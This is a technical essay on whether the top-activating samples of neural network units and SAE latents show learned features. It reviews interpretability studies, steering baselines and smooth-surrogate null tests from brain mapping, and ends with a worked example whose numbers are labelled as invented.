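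Part of this advantage comes from using several concepts, since the same method scored 0.24 when limited to one concept per unit. A stricter test replaced the unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. Perfect predictions would score 1, and always using the unit's average activation would score 0. The method's best version scored only 0.07, and the older methods scored about 0.02 or less.

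Most studies with human raters have used an easier test, in which people see a unit's top images and judge whether a label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. If a unit's top images are nine dog faces, "animal" and "photograph" both have perfect recall, because recall doesn't count the other animals or photographs that leave the unit inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found a related weakness in many common measures, whose scores do not change even after massive changes to the concept labels.

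Oikarinen and colleagues use the correlation between a unit's activation *a* and a concept's presence *c* over the whole dataset *D* instead:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_c}$$

where μ and σ are means and standard deviations. A label now loses points if the concept often appears without activating the unit, or if the unit is often active without the concept.

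Having people check all 50,000 images for one label would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but tends to miss rare concepts. An ImageNet class makes up 50 of the 50,000 images, so a random sample of 180 would contain none of them about five times in six. The final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), samples unevenly instead. It uses SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption fits an image, to estimate which images contain the concept, and then favors images that seem likely to contribute a lot to the correlation. To correct for the uneven sampling, it weights each chosen image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. It also spreads a fifth of the sampling probability evenly over the dataset, so every image has some chance of being chosen.

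Raters' mistakes also matter more for rare concepts. Raters misjudged about 23% of images, so a single rater checking all 50,000 images for one class would mark about 38 of the 50 images that belong to it and more than 11,000 that don't. The study therefore combines several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to appear. Together, the two techniques cut the cost about 40-fold, to $2.16 per label.

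The main experiment tested labels from five methods on 100 units in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Linear explanations, again limited to one concept, did best, but their correlation was only about 0.2. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that they did best because no other method in the test was designed to explain the whole range of activations. SigLIP may also have helped, since it was used both in producing these labels and in the prior for judging them. Methods that had a language model describe the top images did no better than simpler ones, partly because their descriptions were too specific. Such descriptions would be expected if top images share incidental details, such as a background, as near neighbours often do.

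A correlation of 0.2 means that a label accounts for only about 4% of the variance in activation, but the label could still be correct. Suppose a unit reliably detects a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, and its activation on those images is ten standard deviations above the background. The correlation would still be only about 0.3, because small fluctuations on the other 999 images make up most of the variance. The top samples would show very well what the unit responds to most strongly, but would reveal little about the rest of its responses.

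Sampling the whole range also avoids the limits that Geirhos and colleagues proved, because it estimates a unit's behavior on typical inputs instead of guaranteeing it on every input. If a label predicts activation well on a large random sample, it will probably do so on most of the dataset, though it may fail on some unseen images. A full-range sample also contains the images needed to distinguish learning from continuity, such as dogs that look nothing like the image that activates the unit most. These studies didn't measure how far each image was from that peak, so they can't show whether activation follows the concept or simply falls with distance.

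## Can top samples predict what happens when the input or the network is changed?

To test whether people understand a unit, researchers usually hold back some of its top samples and ask people to recognise them. Success is weak evidence for a learned feature, because the continuity explanation predicts it too. Held-out samples near the peak activate the unit strongly and look like the samples people have already seen. Changing one property of an input while holding the rest fixed is a stronger test. Researchers can also change the network's activations directly to find out whether the network uses what a unit computes.

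### Recognising held-out samples

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could predict which images activate units in nine image models. Each trial showed the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least. People then chose which of two new images, one from each extreme, belonged with the strong activators. They were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Optimised images helped less.

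The study's main question was whether scale makes units easier to interpret. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. Neither larger models nor larger training sets raised the scores, and no model scored higher than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Every model was tested with photographs from ImageNet, so the scores could be similar because coherence comes mainly from the dataset. They could also be similar because even a small network learns features that people recognise, so the comparison doesn't favour either explanation.

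For two of the models, the researchers made the task harder by taking the new images from less extreme parts of the ranking, starting at the 99th percentile. The example images stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy. People who can recognise a unit's very top samples therefore often can't predict its responses to images slightly lower in the ranking.

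This doesn't necessarily mean that their label was wrong. One ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the images, so a perfect detector of a single dog breed would run out of images of that breed long before its activations fell to the 99th percentile. The researchers argue that the harder images should show similar behaviour, because the distribution of a unit's activations has a single hump that tapers off smoothly. But a single hump doesn't guarantee that. The function with two equal peaks described earlier has no second hump in its distribution of values either, because both peaks produce the same range of activations.

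### Covering part of a photograph

In an earlier experiment, recognising similar images was less help. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a 90-by-90-pixel square, about a sixth of the image. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. People had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. Both copies came from the same photograph, so the answer depended on which part of it mattered to the channel.

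Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different kind of reference image, or none. People who saw nine optimised images were right 68% of the time. People were right 66% to 67% of the time when they saw the channel's nine top photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred outside one important patch. Those who saw no references were right 60% of the time, and only this group differed significantly from the rest. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

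If people know the answer in some trials and guess in the rest, an accuracy of 60% means they knew it in 20% of trials, and 68% means they knew it in 36%. On this assumption, people knew the answer in only about one more trial in six with the reference images. Optimised images helped no more than top photographs, although they are supposed to be better at isolating causes.

Simple rules that ignored the references did nearly as well. Choosing the copy that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose hidden region varied less in colour. The colour rule is close to a test of the continuity explanation in pixel space. Each square had the average colour of the pixels it replaced. If the region has *n* pixels *x*ₚ with average colour *x̄*, the distance between the photograph *x* and the copy *x*′ is given by

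$$\|x - x'\|^2 = \sum_{p} \|x_p - \bar{x}\|^2 = n\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the colour in the region. The copy with less variation under its square is therefore the one nearer to the original photograph. Nearness predicted which copy kept more activation better than chance did, but not by much.

The result counts against using top samples as a guide to causes, but it doesn't show that the channels had learned nothing. A channel might depend on a single property that people fail to spot, and a square of fixed size might hide that property in both copies or in neither. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation. They also did much better than average on a few channels, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern.

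### Curves drawn to order

If a label is precise enough that researchers can draw what it describes, they can test it on images that no dataset contains. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) did this for ten units in layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, that seemed to respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Many of the top samples for one of them, unit 379, show clocks, so they could also support the label "clock detector".

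The researchers drew curves on a computer and recorded the units' activations for each combination of orientation and radius. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations but a wide range of radii. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

Units with these responses might still detect any shape with the right orientation, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles. A unit responded somewhat when either line of the angle was tangent to its preferred curve, and more when the whole angle resembled that curve. Its activation rose further as they rounded off the corner. Rotated photographs gave consistent results. As a photograph turned away from one unit's preferred orientation, that unit's activation fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation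 rose.

Continuity in pixel space doesn't predict these responses. A plain drawing of a curve is far from a photograph of a clock in pixel space, so nearness to the top samples can't explain why the drawing activates the unit so strongly. Filling in a shape can change many more pixels than turning a thin line, yet turning the line has the larger effect. The units aren't particularly smooth either, since barely perceptible changes in orientation or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

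To see how unit 379 behaves on ordinary images, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 of them, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The images came from evenly spaced intervals over the whole range of activation, and the four groups separated well. But strong activations are rare, and when each level of activation was weighted by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's total activation.

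Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest partly to labelling errors. They visualised which earlier units had caused the activation and found that many of the images contained faint curves that the labellers had missed. They suggest that the unit detects curves better than people do. This may be right, but it makes the claim that the unit detects curves harder to refute, because an image without a visible curve is no longer clear evidence against it.

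### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

Drawings show what activates the units but not how the network computes the response. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the weights. The units in layer 3b receive much of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Each earlier detector connects to each later one through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position.

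When the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights in the grid lie along the shape of the curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point where the full curve should pass. When the earlier detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative. The whole pattern rotates with the later unit's preferred orientation. In the following layers, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors.

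Weights drawn at random would almost never line up along a curve, let alone do so repeatedly at matching rotations, so this arrangement is evidence that training produced the response. Top samples can't reveal it, even if they are perfectly coherent.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then checked their account by setting all the weights of a small network by hand, using the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. They report that its units respond approximately as the original units do to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-set network has around 50,000 parameters and handles colours and textures less well than the original. It reproduces the main response to shape, so the explanation is good enough to predict activations on new drawings, though not on every photograph.

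Curves are unusually convenient to study because two numbers describe most of what the researchers needed to vary. Even so, the study of these ten units took months, not the week the researchers expected. They also don't rule out that rare images of some other kind activate the units.

Olah and colleagues found a related mechanism for dog heads in later layers. Separate groups of units detect left-facing and right-facing heads, and each group inhibits the other. Later units combine the two groups and respond to heads facing either way. Photographs of dogs facing opposite ways can be far apart in pixel space, so this circuit would explain why one unit has top samples from separate neighbourhoods. The researchers had inferred the mechanism from the weights but had not yet tested it by editing them.

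### Patterns that the network never uses

Changing the input shows what activates a unit, but not whether the rest of the network uses the unit's output. The Alignment Forum post that warned of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) dividing a curve into segments also describes a model that computes a function of two inputs, *x* and *y*. Every data point lies on a complicated curve, but the model doesn't use this relationship between *x* and *y*. Someone who examines only the activations could find the curve and wrongly conclude that the model has learned it.

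A second example shows why top samples are no protection against this mistake. Ten units together approximate *x*², and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of them, ⟨*w*, *h*⟩, where *h* is the vector of their activations. Adding α times a direction *d* to *h* changes the sum by

$$\langle w, h + \alpha d \rangle - \langle w, h \rangle = \alpha \langle w, d \rangle$$

This is zero for every *d* at right angles to *w*, so nine of the ten dimensions have no effect on the output. The post warns that in a large layer that computes thousands of such functions at once, many directions could look related to a particular task when researchers read their top samples, even though the model never uses those directions.

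One reader replied that interventions can distinguish what the model uses from what is only present in the data. Researchers can add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations (steering) or remove the direction (ablation), then check whether the output changes as the label implies. The ablation experiments on image classifiers described earlier gave some evidence favoring single units over random directions.

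Others in the discussion objected that an effect from steering along *d* shows that *d* overlaps with something the model uses, but not that the model uses *d* itself. For example, if *w* and *d* both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, steering along *d* changes the sum half as much as steering along *w* does.

Suppose a model processes colour and shape separately, but an SAE learns one latent for red squares, another for blue squares, and so on. The red-square latent would have perfectly coherent top samples, and steering with it would change the output, even though the model has no separate feature for red squares. That latent may be good enough for someone who wants to know which concepts the model represents, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model computes its answer.

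### A baseline that changed the result

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output, so steering experiments need a comparison too. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) hoped to recognise features without top samples or labelled data, by finding directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. They moved an activation vector *x* in GPT-2 along a direction *d*, to *x* + α*d*, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed as α grew.

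Small changes to the activation vector *x* had almost no effect, and Heimersheim and Mendel call this range a plateau. The plateau was shorter when they moved *x* towards the activation vector of an unrelated text than towards a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real ones. This fitted their hypothesis, because two real activation vectors should differ in a limited number of features, so moving from one towards the other concentrates the change on directions the model uses.

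Later that year, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a problem with these directions. Moving from *x* towards a target means adding a multiple of

$$d = x_{\text{target}} - x$$

which contains −*x* and so partly erases the original activation, whatever the target is. They replaced it with the difference between two other vectors, *x*₁ − *x*₂, either both real or both random. On about two million tokens of text, the directions containing −*x* had larger effects than the new ones. With the new directions, the gap between real and random almost disappeared. It isn't obvious why erasing *x* had favoured real targets, since both of the original directions did it. Heimersheim added a note to the first report saying that the baseline might largely explain the difference.

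Whether SAE latents affect the output more than random directions can also depend on how one draws the random directions. Lee and Heimersheim steered GPT-2 along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive on the text. This changed the output more than steering along directions drawn uniformly at random. However, uniform draws ignore that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Compared with differences between random vectors that had a realistic covariance, some SAEs' latents had more effect and others less, depending on the type of SAE and how many of its latents are active at once.

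*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested whether latents are enough to build a realistic activation. The researchers combined latents into artificial vectors, guided by statistics of real latents' behavior. Small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's output, but the artificial vectors lacked this plateau. The latents, or this way of combining them, therefore leave out something that keeps the output stable under small changes.

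### Causal tests of SAE latents in 2026

Two later experiments applied such tests to newer language models and reached different conclusions about SAEs. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) compared latents with contrastive directions, which come from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. One such direction was the difference between a model's average activations over thirty English prompts and over thirty matching Mandarin prompts. Other directions contrasted male with female, and the programming languages Python and Haskell. The random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated texts. These differences have a realistic covariance and don't contain −*x*.

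The researchers rotated activation vectors in an early layer of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 towards each direction and measured the change near the end of the network. Contrastive directions had a clear effect at much smaller angles than random ones. SAE latents behaved much like random directions in most cases, which the researchers take as evidence that SAEs don't find the features the models compute with. The effect of the language direction also matched its label. In Qwen 3, rotating activations about 20 degrees from English towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

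The comparison may understate the latents' importance. Switching to Mandarin changes nearly every word that follows, whereas a latent for one kind of phrase might be important to the model but have little effect on most texts. A weak response could therefore come from a narrow feature that the model does use.

A follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoids part of this problem by comparing directions with their own mixtures. Take two directions and measure how far one has to rotate along each before the output changes by a set amount. Then do the same for mixtures of the two. If *u* and *v* are a mixture's components, each as a share of the rotation needed along that direction alone, the researchers fit the curve

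$$|u|^p + |v|^p = 1$$

When *p* is 2, the curve is a circle and the model is equally sensitive to the original directions and mixtures of them. When *p* is greater than 2, the model is more sensitive to the original directions than to mixtures. The distance to the curve along an equal mixture is 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times the distance along either original direction.

| Kind of direction | Average *p* | 95% confidence interval | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
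|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| Directions optimised for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

By this measure, SAE latents can be distinguished from all three kinds of control, although the difference is small. The two experiments are compatible because a latent can require as much rotation as a random direction but slightly less than a mixture of latents. The positive result for SAEs comes from 33 latents in one layer of Gemma 2, chosen because they were the most active on a sample of web text. It may not hold for rarer latents, which often have the most specific labels.

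The researchers had hoped to find new features by searching for directions with a high *p*. In early attempts they found such directions, but these did not otherwise behave like features.

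## Which controls together would separate the two explanations?

A unit's top nine samples could be coherent because any equally smooth function would produce coherent samples, because any direction in the trained layer would, or because of something specific to that unit. Each control described so far tests only some of these explanations, so an experiment has to apply several controls to the same units, using the same dataset and coherence measure.

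### What each claim predicts

The table lists the predictions. Thinning a neighbourhood means keeping only samples that are at least a distance *R* apart before ranking them. A single-property edit changes one thing in an image, such as the direction a dog is facing.

| Control | Any smooth function would do | Any direction in this layer would do | This unit is special |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions in the same layer | As coherent as the unit | As coherent as the unit | Less coherent |
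| Untrained weights | As coherent as the unit | Less coherent | Less coherent |
| Changed dataset | A new pattern around each new peak | The pattern may return, but also for other directions | The pattern returns if the dataset contains the property |
| Neighbourhood thinned by pixel distance | Coherence falls to about the level of random images | Coherence remains | Coherence remains |
| Single-property edits | Activation depends on the size of the edit, whatever the property | Most directions respond to the property as strongly as the unit | The unit responds more strongly than most directions |
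| Intervention on activations | No more effect than for a random direction | No more effect than for a random direction | A larger effect, on outputs related to the property |

Comparing the unit with random directions can rule out the any-direction claim if the random directions' top samples are clearly less coherent than the unit's. If they are equally coherent, the unit's top nine samples are no evidence that it is special, but the result fits both of the other claims.

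Comparing trained units with untrained ones helps to separate the two explanations. If the untrained units have incoherent top samples, smoothness and architecture are probably not enough to explain coherent top samples in trained units. However, an untrained unit is usually smoother than the trained unit it is compared with, and the comparison can't show whether an effect comes from the unit or from its layer.

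Testing a unit on a different dataset can show that its label is wrong. If a unit is labeled a dog detector, but the new dataset contains many dogs and none of them rank highly, the unit is not simply a dog detector. If the top samples show the same pattern in both datasets, that is evidence against pixel-level smoothness as the explanation, but other directions in the layer might also show that pattern in both datasets.

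Thinning the samples until no two lie within *R* of each other can rule out nearness as the cause, but only in the space where the researchers measured distance. The result is harder to interpret in representation space. If all the dog samples lie within *R* of one another there, thinning leaves only one, and even a perfect dog detector will no longer have several dogs among its top samples. Researchers would therefore need to try several values of *R* and report how many samples with the property being tested remain at each.

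Editing an input can show that a property affects a unit, if equally large edits to other properties affect the unit less. The test also needs random directions for comparison, because many directions in a layer that represents dogs well will respond to dogs. Intervening on the unit shows whether the network uses it. But a unit can affect the output for reasons unrelated to its label, and a network can learn a response that it hardly uses.

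### Top samples and nearest neighbours

None of these six controls directly measures how far nearness to a unit's peak could explain its top nine samples. A simple way to measure this is to compare the unit's top *k* samples, *T*, with a set *N* made up of the peak *x*\* and its *k* − 1 nearest neighbours. Researchers can compare how coherent the two sets are and how many images they share, choosing the neighbours once by pixel distance and once by distance in the unit's layer.

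If *T* and *N* are mostly the same images in pixel space, the top samples are near-duplicates and the continuity explanation is sufficient. If the pixel neighbours share only a pale background while the top samples all show dogs, nearness in pixels can't explain the dogs. In representation space, the two sets may contain different images but be equally coherent, for example because both come from a cluster of thousands of dogs. The layer's grouping alone would then be enough to produce a coherent set. The locality score that Bolukbasi and colleagues used would be close to zero here, because it compares distances and not what the images show.

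A more sensitive version takes samples from the whole dataset. Pair each photograph of a dog, *x*ᵢ⁺, with a photograph without a dog, *x*ᵢ⁻, that is equally far from the peak. The average difference in activation over *n* such pairs is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-) \right], \qquad \|x_i^+ - x^*\| \approx \|x_i^- - x^*\|$$

If activation depended only on distance from the peak, Δ would be zero. A positive Δ means the unit responds more to dogs than their distance from the peak can explain. However, few functions fall at the same rate in every direction, so even a random smooth function will have a non-zero Δ for some properties. To judge whether the unit's Δ is large, it must be compared with the values for random functions, using the same automatic procedure to choose a property for the unit and for each random function. The label should come from one half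 of the dataset and Δ from the other, so that the top samples that suggested the label don't also help to confirm it.

### Smooth random maps in brain research

Researchers who compare brain maps have a similar problem. A brain map gives each region a value, such as the thickness of the cortex or the activity of a gene, and nearby regions tend to have similar values (spatial autocorrelation). *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation of geometric eigenmodes* explains that this reduces the true number of degrees of freedom, which makes chance matches between maps more common. A standard test that treats regions as independent will then find significant correlations between unrelated maps.

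Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, address this by comparing a real map with random maps that are equally smooth, called surrogates. They measure smoothness with a variogram, which records how much values differ at each distance *h*:

$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \text{average of } (a_i - a_j)^2 \text{ over pairs about } h \text{ apart}$$

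For a smooth map, γ is small at short distances and rises with *h*. For a map of independent random values, it is flat. Their algorithm, adapted from geostatistics, makes each surrogate in four steps:

1. Shuffle the map's values among the regions, which destroys both the pattern and the smoothness.
2. Replace each value with a weighted average over its nearest neighbours, giving closer ones more weight.
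3. Rescale the result and add random noise so that its variogram matches the original's as closely as possible.
4. Repeat the smoothing with different numbers of neighbours and keep the version with the best match.

When Burt and colleagues correlated pairs of these surrogates, 91% of the correlations were significant at the 5% level under a standard test, although the surrogates had random layouts. They also found a correlation of −0.43 between a region's distance from the primary visual cortex and the main pattern of gene expression across the cortex. Its *p*-value was 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ under the standard test but 0.25 against smooth surrogates. A measure related to myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, is higher in sensory networks than in association networks. That difference remained significant against the smooth surrogates, though its *p*-value rose from below 0.0001 to 0.01.

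The choice of null hypothesis can have a larger effect on a whole research method. Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, studied a common way of finding which categories of genes match a brain map. With the usual null hypothesis, which assigns genes to categories at random, 9 of their 14 analyses of mouse and human maps produced at least one significant category. That number fell to one when the null used maps of random numbers, and to zero when the random maps were also smooth.

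They also ran the usual method on maps of random numbers. On average, it found a category significant 875 times as often in mice, and 582 times as often in humans, as it did when they also scrambled the gene data. The categories most prone to false positives included learning and synaptic plasticity, which seem plausible for a brain map. In a survey of published analyses, categories with higher false-positive rates were also reported more often. Nine dog faces could mislead in the same way, because people have little reason to check the null hypothesis when a result makes sense to them.

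### Random functions as smooth as a unit

The same algorithm can test a unit if samples in the dataset replace brain regions, the unit's activations replace the regions' values, and distance between samples, in pixels or in the layer's representation, replaces distance across the brain. Each surrogate is then a random function on the same samples with about the same smoothness as the unit. Researchers would score the coherence of each surrogate's top nine samples. If many surrogates score as high as the unit, smoothness and the arrangement of the data are enough to explain the unit's score.

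The variogram suits this purpose better than the Lipschitz constant *L*. If no slope exceeds *L*, then

$$\gamma(h) \le \tfrac{1}{2} L^2 h^2$$

but a single steep region can make *L* far larger than the slopes between most samples. The quantity √(2γ(*h*))/*h* is the typical slope (the root mean square) between samples a distance *h* apart. Matching the variogram therefore gives the continuity explanation a fair test, on functions that change about as fast as the unit does between real samples.

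A full table of distances between ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would take about 10 gigabytes, which is manageable. For maps with about 30,000 points, Burt and colleagues kept only each point's 1,000 nearest neighbours and fitted the variogram to random subsets of 1,000 points.

Their algorithm assumes that values are normally distributed and that the map is about equally smooth everywhere. Many units violate both assumptions because they are inactive on most images and strongly active on a few. Researchers could use the values before ReLU, which avoids thousands of ties at zero, and transform them to a normal distribution, as Burt and colleagues suggest for brain maps. This preserves the unit's ranking of images. Uneven smoothness is harder to correct. A variogram averaged over the whole dataset mostly reflects ordinary images, so a surrogate may be much smoother or rougher near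 its peak than the unit is. Fitting a separate variogram to pairs that include a strongly activating image would show how large this mismatch is.

In pixel space, few photographs have close neighbours, so the variogram will probably be almost flat and the surrogates will be little better than shuffled values. Most units with coherent top samples should pass that comparison easily. The surrogates should be a stronger control in representation space, where similar images lie closer together. However, a surrogate can peak anywhere, whereas a unit's top samples lie at the edge of its layer's data. Random directions also have their top samples at the edge, but their variograms may not match the unit's, so an experiment needs both controls.

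Another control is to compare a unit with real units of similar smoothness. *Organization of neuropeptide systems in the human brain* (2026), a study of receptor genes, uses smooth surrogates but also compares each gene with other real genes that match it in spatial autocorrelation and distribution of values. The same comparison would show whether a unit is unusual for its layer. But if training had made every unit coherent, no unit would look unusual.

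A more realistic null can produce more significant results. In the study by Fulcher and colleagues, the usual null gave 8 significant gene categories for a map of inhibitory cell density in the mouse cortex, while random maps gave 149. The map followed a pattern that dominates gene expression, so the randomly chosen genes in the usual null matched it too. In a layer like AlexNet's first fully connected one, where a few dozen patterns dominate, a unit could likewise look ordinary compared with random directions but remarkable compared with smooth surrogates.

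Researchers should also run the whole test on functions that have learned nothing. NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a benchmark for brain-mapping software, does this with pairs of independently drawn smooth maps, so every significant correlation is a false positive. The choice of test statistic can matter as much as the choice of null. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* (2024), a comparison of null models, found that with some statistics, several random maps matched every simulated set of genes, even though the null preserved smoothness.

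### Scoring coherence without the researcher's eye

A test with thousands of random functions needs an automatic measure of coherence. Leavitt and Morcos also give a reason not to rely on visual inspection, which can work like a Rorschach test and reinforce what a researcher already believes.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that splits a unit into several subunits whose values add up to the original. Bağcı and colleagues used two kinds of automatic score to test whether these subunits had more coherent top images than those of other methods. They arranged each unit's top nine images in a grid and showed pairs of grids to three vision-language models, which take both images and text. Each model described what the images in each grid shared, then chose the more coherent grid. Bağcı and colleagues showed every pair in both orders to reduce any preference for one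 side, and the majority decided the winner.

This procedure would work well for comparing a unit with a null. Judges would see one grid of the unit's top nine samples and one of a random function's, without knowing which was which. If the unit were no more coherent than the random functions, judges would choose its grid about half the time. The instructions would need care, because those in *DUNE* count a shared colour or texture as coherence just as much as a shared object. Near neighbours often share colours, so researchers testing for a dog detector should also check whether the descriptions mention dogs.

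The other score, the C-Score, is the average similarity between a unit's top 100 images. Each image *i* has an embedding *e*ᵢ of length 1 and a weight *w*ᵢ that increases with its activation:

$$C = \frac{\left\| \sum_i w_i e_i \right\|^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}{\left( \sum_i w_i \right)^2 - \sum_i w_i^2}$$

Subtracting the squared weights removes each image's similarity to itself, which leaves a weighted average of the cosines between different images. Equal weights would be better for a comparison with random functions, because the score would then depend only on which images are at the top. With nine images, the score would be the average of 36 pairwise cosines.

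Bağcı and colleagues computed the C-Score with embeddings from the network they were studying, and one of their experiments shows why this is risky. They built two alternative sets of features by clustering the network's activations and using the cluster centres as directions. These scored about 80% and 79% on the C-Score, compared with 65% for the main method and 36% for a control that split units at random. But of the five versions tested, the judges ranked the 80% alternative third and the 79% one last, below the random control. Bağcı and colleagues say the high scores were to be expected, since the cluster centres came from the same space that the C-Score uses. The disagreement could also be partly because the judges saw nine images and the C-Score used 100.

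Drawing smooth functions in a layer and scoring their top samples in the same layer would be a worse problem for a test of continuity than a bias in favour of one method. Images that are close together in a layer have similar embeddings there by definition, so the score would measure their nearness rather than whether they share a property.

An encoder trained separately avoids that circularity. Bağcı and colleagues also used CLIP to calculate the similarity of each unit's top 30 images. These scores conflicted sharply with the judges' choices for one method, a form of matrix factorisation. Its features won 78% of the judges' comparisons, more than any other method's, while the network's original units won only 43%. Yet the CLIP similarity of its features was 56%, below the original units' 60%. Separate encoders and the judges may also have learned similar groupings from similar photographs.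 It would therefore be sensible to have people rate a random sample of the grids without knowing their source, and to report each score separately.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A layer has 256 units, and researchers rank 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activate each unit. They score each unit's top nine photographs by their average cosine similarity in an encoder trained separately from the network. One unit's top nine show dogs and score 0.62.

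For each of four comparisons, the researchers draw 99,999 functions and score their top nines in the same way. If *b* of them score at least as high as the unit, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + 99{,}999}$$

| Source of the functions (all figures invented) | Average score | Number scoring 0.62 or more | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in untrained copies of the network | 0.34 | 1 | 0.00002 |
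| Surrogates as smooth as the unit in pixel space | 0.31 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Surrogates as smooth as the unit in representation space | 0.47 | 1,199 | 0.012 |
| Random directions in the same layer | 0.49 | 2,999 | 0.03 |

All four *p*-values are below 0.05, but the researchers tested 256 units and would expect about 13 to reach that level by chance in each comparison. The tests are also related, because every unit ranks the same photographs. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes*, a study of brain networks, corrects for many tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for any dependence between them. The procedure sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with

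$$\frac{i}{256} \times \frac{0.05}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{256}} \approx 0.000032 \, i$$

The procedure finds the largest *i* whose *p*-value is within its limit, and every unit up to that position passes. The limits range from 0.000032 to 0.0082. The researchers drew so many functions because the strictest limit is so small. With 10,000 draws, the number used in the study of brain networks, no *p*-value could fall below about 0.0001, so if only one unit stood out, it could not pass.

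The dog unit passes the comparisons with untrained units and with pixel-space surrogates, since both *p*-values are below even the strictest limit. It fails the other two, whose *p*-values of 0.012 and 0.03 are above even the most lenient limit. The architecture and smoothness in pixel space are therefore unlikely to explain the nine dogs. However, these results don't show that the unit is special, because among 256 units, a few would probably score this high just because their input comes from a layer that already groups dogs together.

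The label could still be right. Suppose the researchers fix it as "dog heads" and take 200 new photographs of dogs. They make two copies of each, one with the dog's head covered and one with a different region covered, so that both copies are equally far from the original. For the unit and for 9,999 random directions, they measure how much more the activation falls, in standard deviations, when the head is covered than when the other region is. Nine of the random directions show at least as large a difference as the unit, so *p* is (9 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.001. They don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because they chose one unit and one label before collecting these data.

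The unit therefore responds to dog heads more than nearly all directions in its layer do, although its top nine images were not good enough evidence of that. To test whether the network uses this response, the researchers would still have to remove the unit and check whether accuracy on dogs falls more than when they remove a random direction.
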